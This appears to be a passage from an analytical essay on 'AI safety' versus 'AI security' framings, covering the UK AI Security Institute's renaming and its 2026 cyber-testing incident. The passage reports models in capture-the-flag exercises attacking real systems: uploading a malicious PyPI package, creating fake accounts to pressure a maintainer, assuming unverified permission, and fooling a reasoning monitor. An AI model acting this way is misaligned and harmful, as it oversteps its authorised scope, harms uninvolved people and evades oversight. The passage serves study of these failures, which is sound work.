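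Hazard analysis needs a defined setting and an estimate of how likely each hazard is. A general-purpose model has no single setting, so Khlaaf recommends a separate assessment for every intended use and leaves estimating likelihoods to later research. This approach suits a hospital buying one application better than a company about to release a model to everyone.

Singhal counts refusal training as security because it enforces a boundary that the developer drew. In discussing blame, Singhal points out that people produced the training data, ranked the answers, wrote the model's constitution and set the thresholds for testing it. When a model "goes rogue", it has overstepped a limit set by people who had not anticipated the circumstances. On this account, a jailbreak can't be a failure of the model's own values, because those values came from people. Borrowing an example from the sociologist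 Bruno Latour, Singhal observes that a gun locked in a safe is secure, but laws, training and norms make a society safe from guns.

Singhal anticipates the objection that developers' safety frameworks already assess the harm a deployed model might do, and replies that the developer still picks the risks, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards. This argument is about definitions and leaves open how well the safeguards work, so a developer can't use it to decide whether a jailbreak test or a test of dispositions would better predict harm. It does imply that incident reports should cover who decided what, as well as what the model did.

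### The UK institute's new name

Singhal sees the same shift from safety to security in government. On 14 February 2025, the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and it would gain a criminal misuse team run jointly with the Home Office. But Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change".

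Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other programmes in the department were dealing with bias. He added that the institute could not look only at people who misuse AI, because risks might come "from the models themselves".

Critics expected the institute's work to narrow. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quoted Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who saw a move away from safety and towards national security. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute interpreted the partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence.

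The institute's later publications, listed in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, cover much more than the new name suggests. They include an automated jailbreak technique and studies of fraud and cyberattacks, but the institute has also tested models for sabotage and deliberate underperformance, studied flattery and political persuasion, and measured how much AI helps people at work. In February 2026 it announced funding for 60 alignment projects. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. Souly had earlier led the work on the jailbreak benchmark StrongREJECT.

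The list of publications shows that the government dropped bias as a topic, as it said it would, and that the institute studies both attackers and models' dispositions under the name "security". It doesn't show how the institute divided its money or staff.

### Attacks that no person intended

In July 2026 AISI had to classify an incident in its own testing. It had given Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model breaks into a simulated network to retrieve hidden data. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's cybersecurity filters were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press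 the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three similar cases that month, and the company later found a fourth. Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it.

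Classifying by intent, as Lin and colleagues do, gives no clear answer here. No person meant to harm the victims, since the testers had asked for an attack on a fictional target. The victims still faced malware, stolen credentials and fake identities, as they would have with a human attacker. PyPI's security systems could remove the package without any information about intent. But whether the model made an honest mistake matters a great deal to the developer.

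Anthropic changed its answer to that question within six weeks. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed they were in a simulation. At the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed an operational security failure and two alignment problems. In its full assessment in September, Anthropic withdrew the July judgement, which had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now found that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that let them carry on, and recklessness, continuing to pursue the task even when this could cause harm.

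To find out what Mythos 5 could have known, the researchers took each piece of evidence from the PyPI run and showed it in isolation to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems, but during the run the model had clearly said this about only 1%. The researchers then cut the record of the run at chosen points, changed what the model had just seen, and let it continue.

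| Change to the record | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Hints that the internet was real, just before it committed to the package | Said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but acted outside the test environment about as often as before (45%) |
| A plain statement that the connection led to the real internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so |
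| A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, immediately before a harmful action | Stopped in 90% of replays |
| The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of replays |

The plain statement worked, so Mythos 5 was not simply indifferent to real harm. It took a risk by acting on a doubtful assumption that there would be none. Anthropic concludes that awareness of possible harm was not enough to deter the model, but the hints are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the model rarely showed such awareness even with them. When asked directly whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged this in only 17% of replays with the hints and 10% without them.

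The other models need different diagnoses. Opus 4.7 attacked even though it had recognised that its target was real, but it did so much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Its main fault seems to have been assuming, without checking, that it had permission. An unreleased research model had stopped when it realised its target was real, and in July Anthropic took this as a reason for optimism, but the same model kept attacking in most of the later replays.

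UK AISI also used a security label at first, calling the case "a serious security incident" in an August statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. It could not yet say when the model had understood that its actions were real. In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) also treated the case as a matter of alignment, which it defined as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. The institute kept the security lesson separate, because a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

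*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the AISI exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The LessWrong argument depends on this pattern, in which a model knows an act is harmful and does it anyway, and here it appeared without a jailbreak. The evidence is indirect, because a model's answer to a direct question doesn't prove that it had the harm in mind when it attacked.

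Singhal's question about who decided what has several answers here. The Record reported that AISI acknowledged its own design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree". The exercise had no apparent solution, which pushed the model towards more extreme methods. According to Cyber Daily, the testers also had not thought it clearly necessary to rule out social engineering when a model had alignment training, so they had in effect relied on the model's alignment instead of a security measure.

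Human mistakes don't explain why models behave differently in the same set-up, though. In Anthropic's simulation of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Singhal could correctly answer that people trained those models too, but a developer couldn't tell from that which part of the training to change.

Each label led Anthropic to different work. For security, it asked outside testers to seal their test environments, monitor runs as they happen, and phrase limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. For alignment, it added a pre-release test with a misconfigured exercise that a model can't solve within the permitted scope. The two also interact. Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth,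 whatever the models had concluded about their environment. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the PyPI attack, because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

It is still unclear how much the newer models have improved. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the better results. Mythos 5 had also said that nothing was real, but it was attacking real people at the time. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment even when the model makes this claim.
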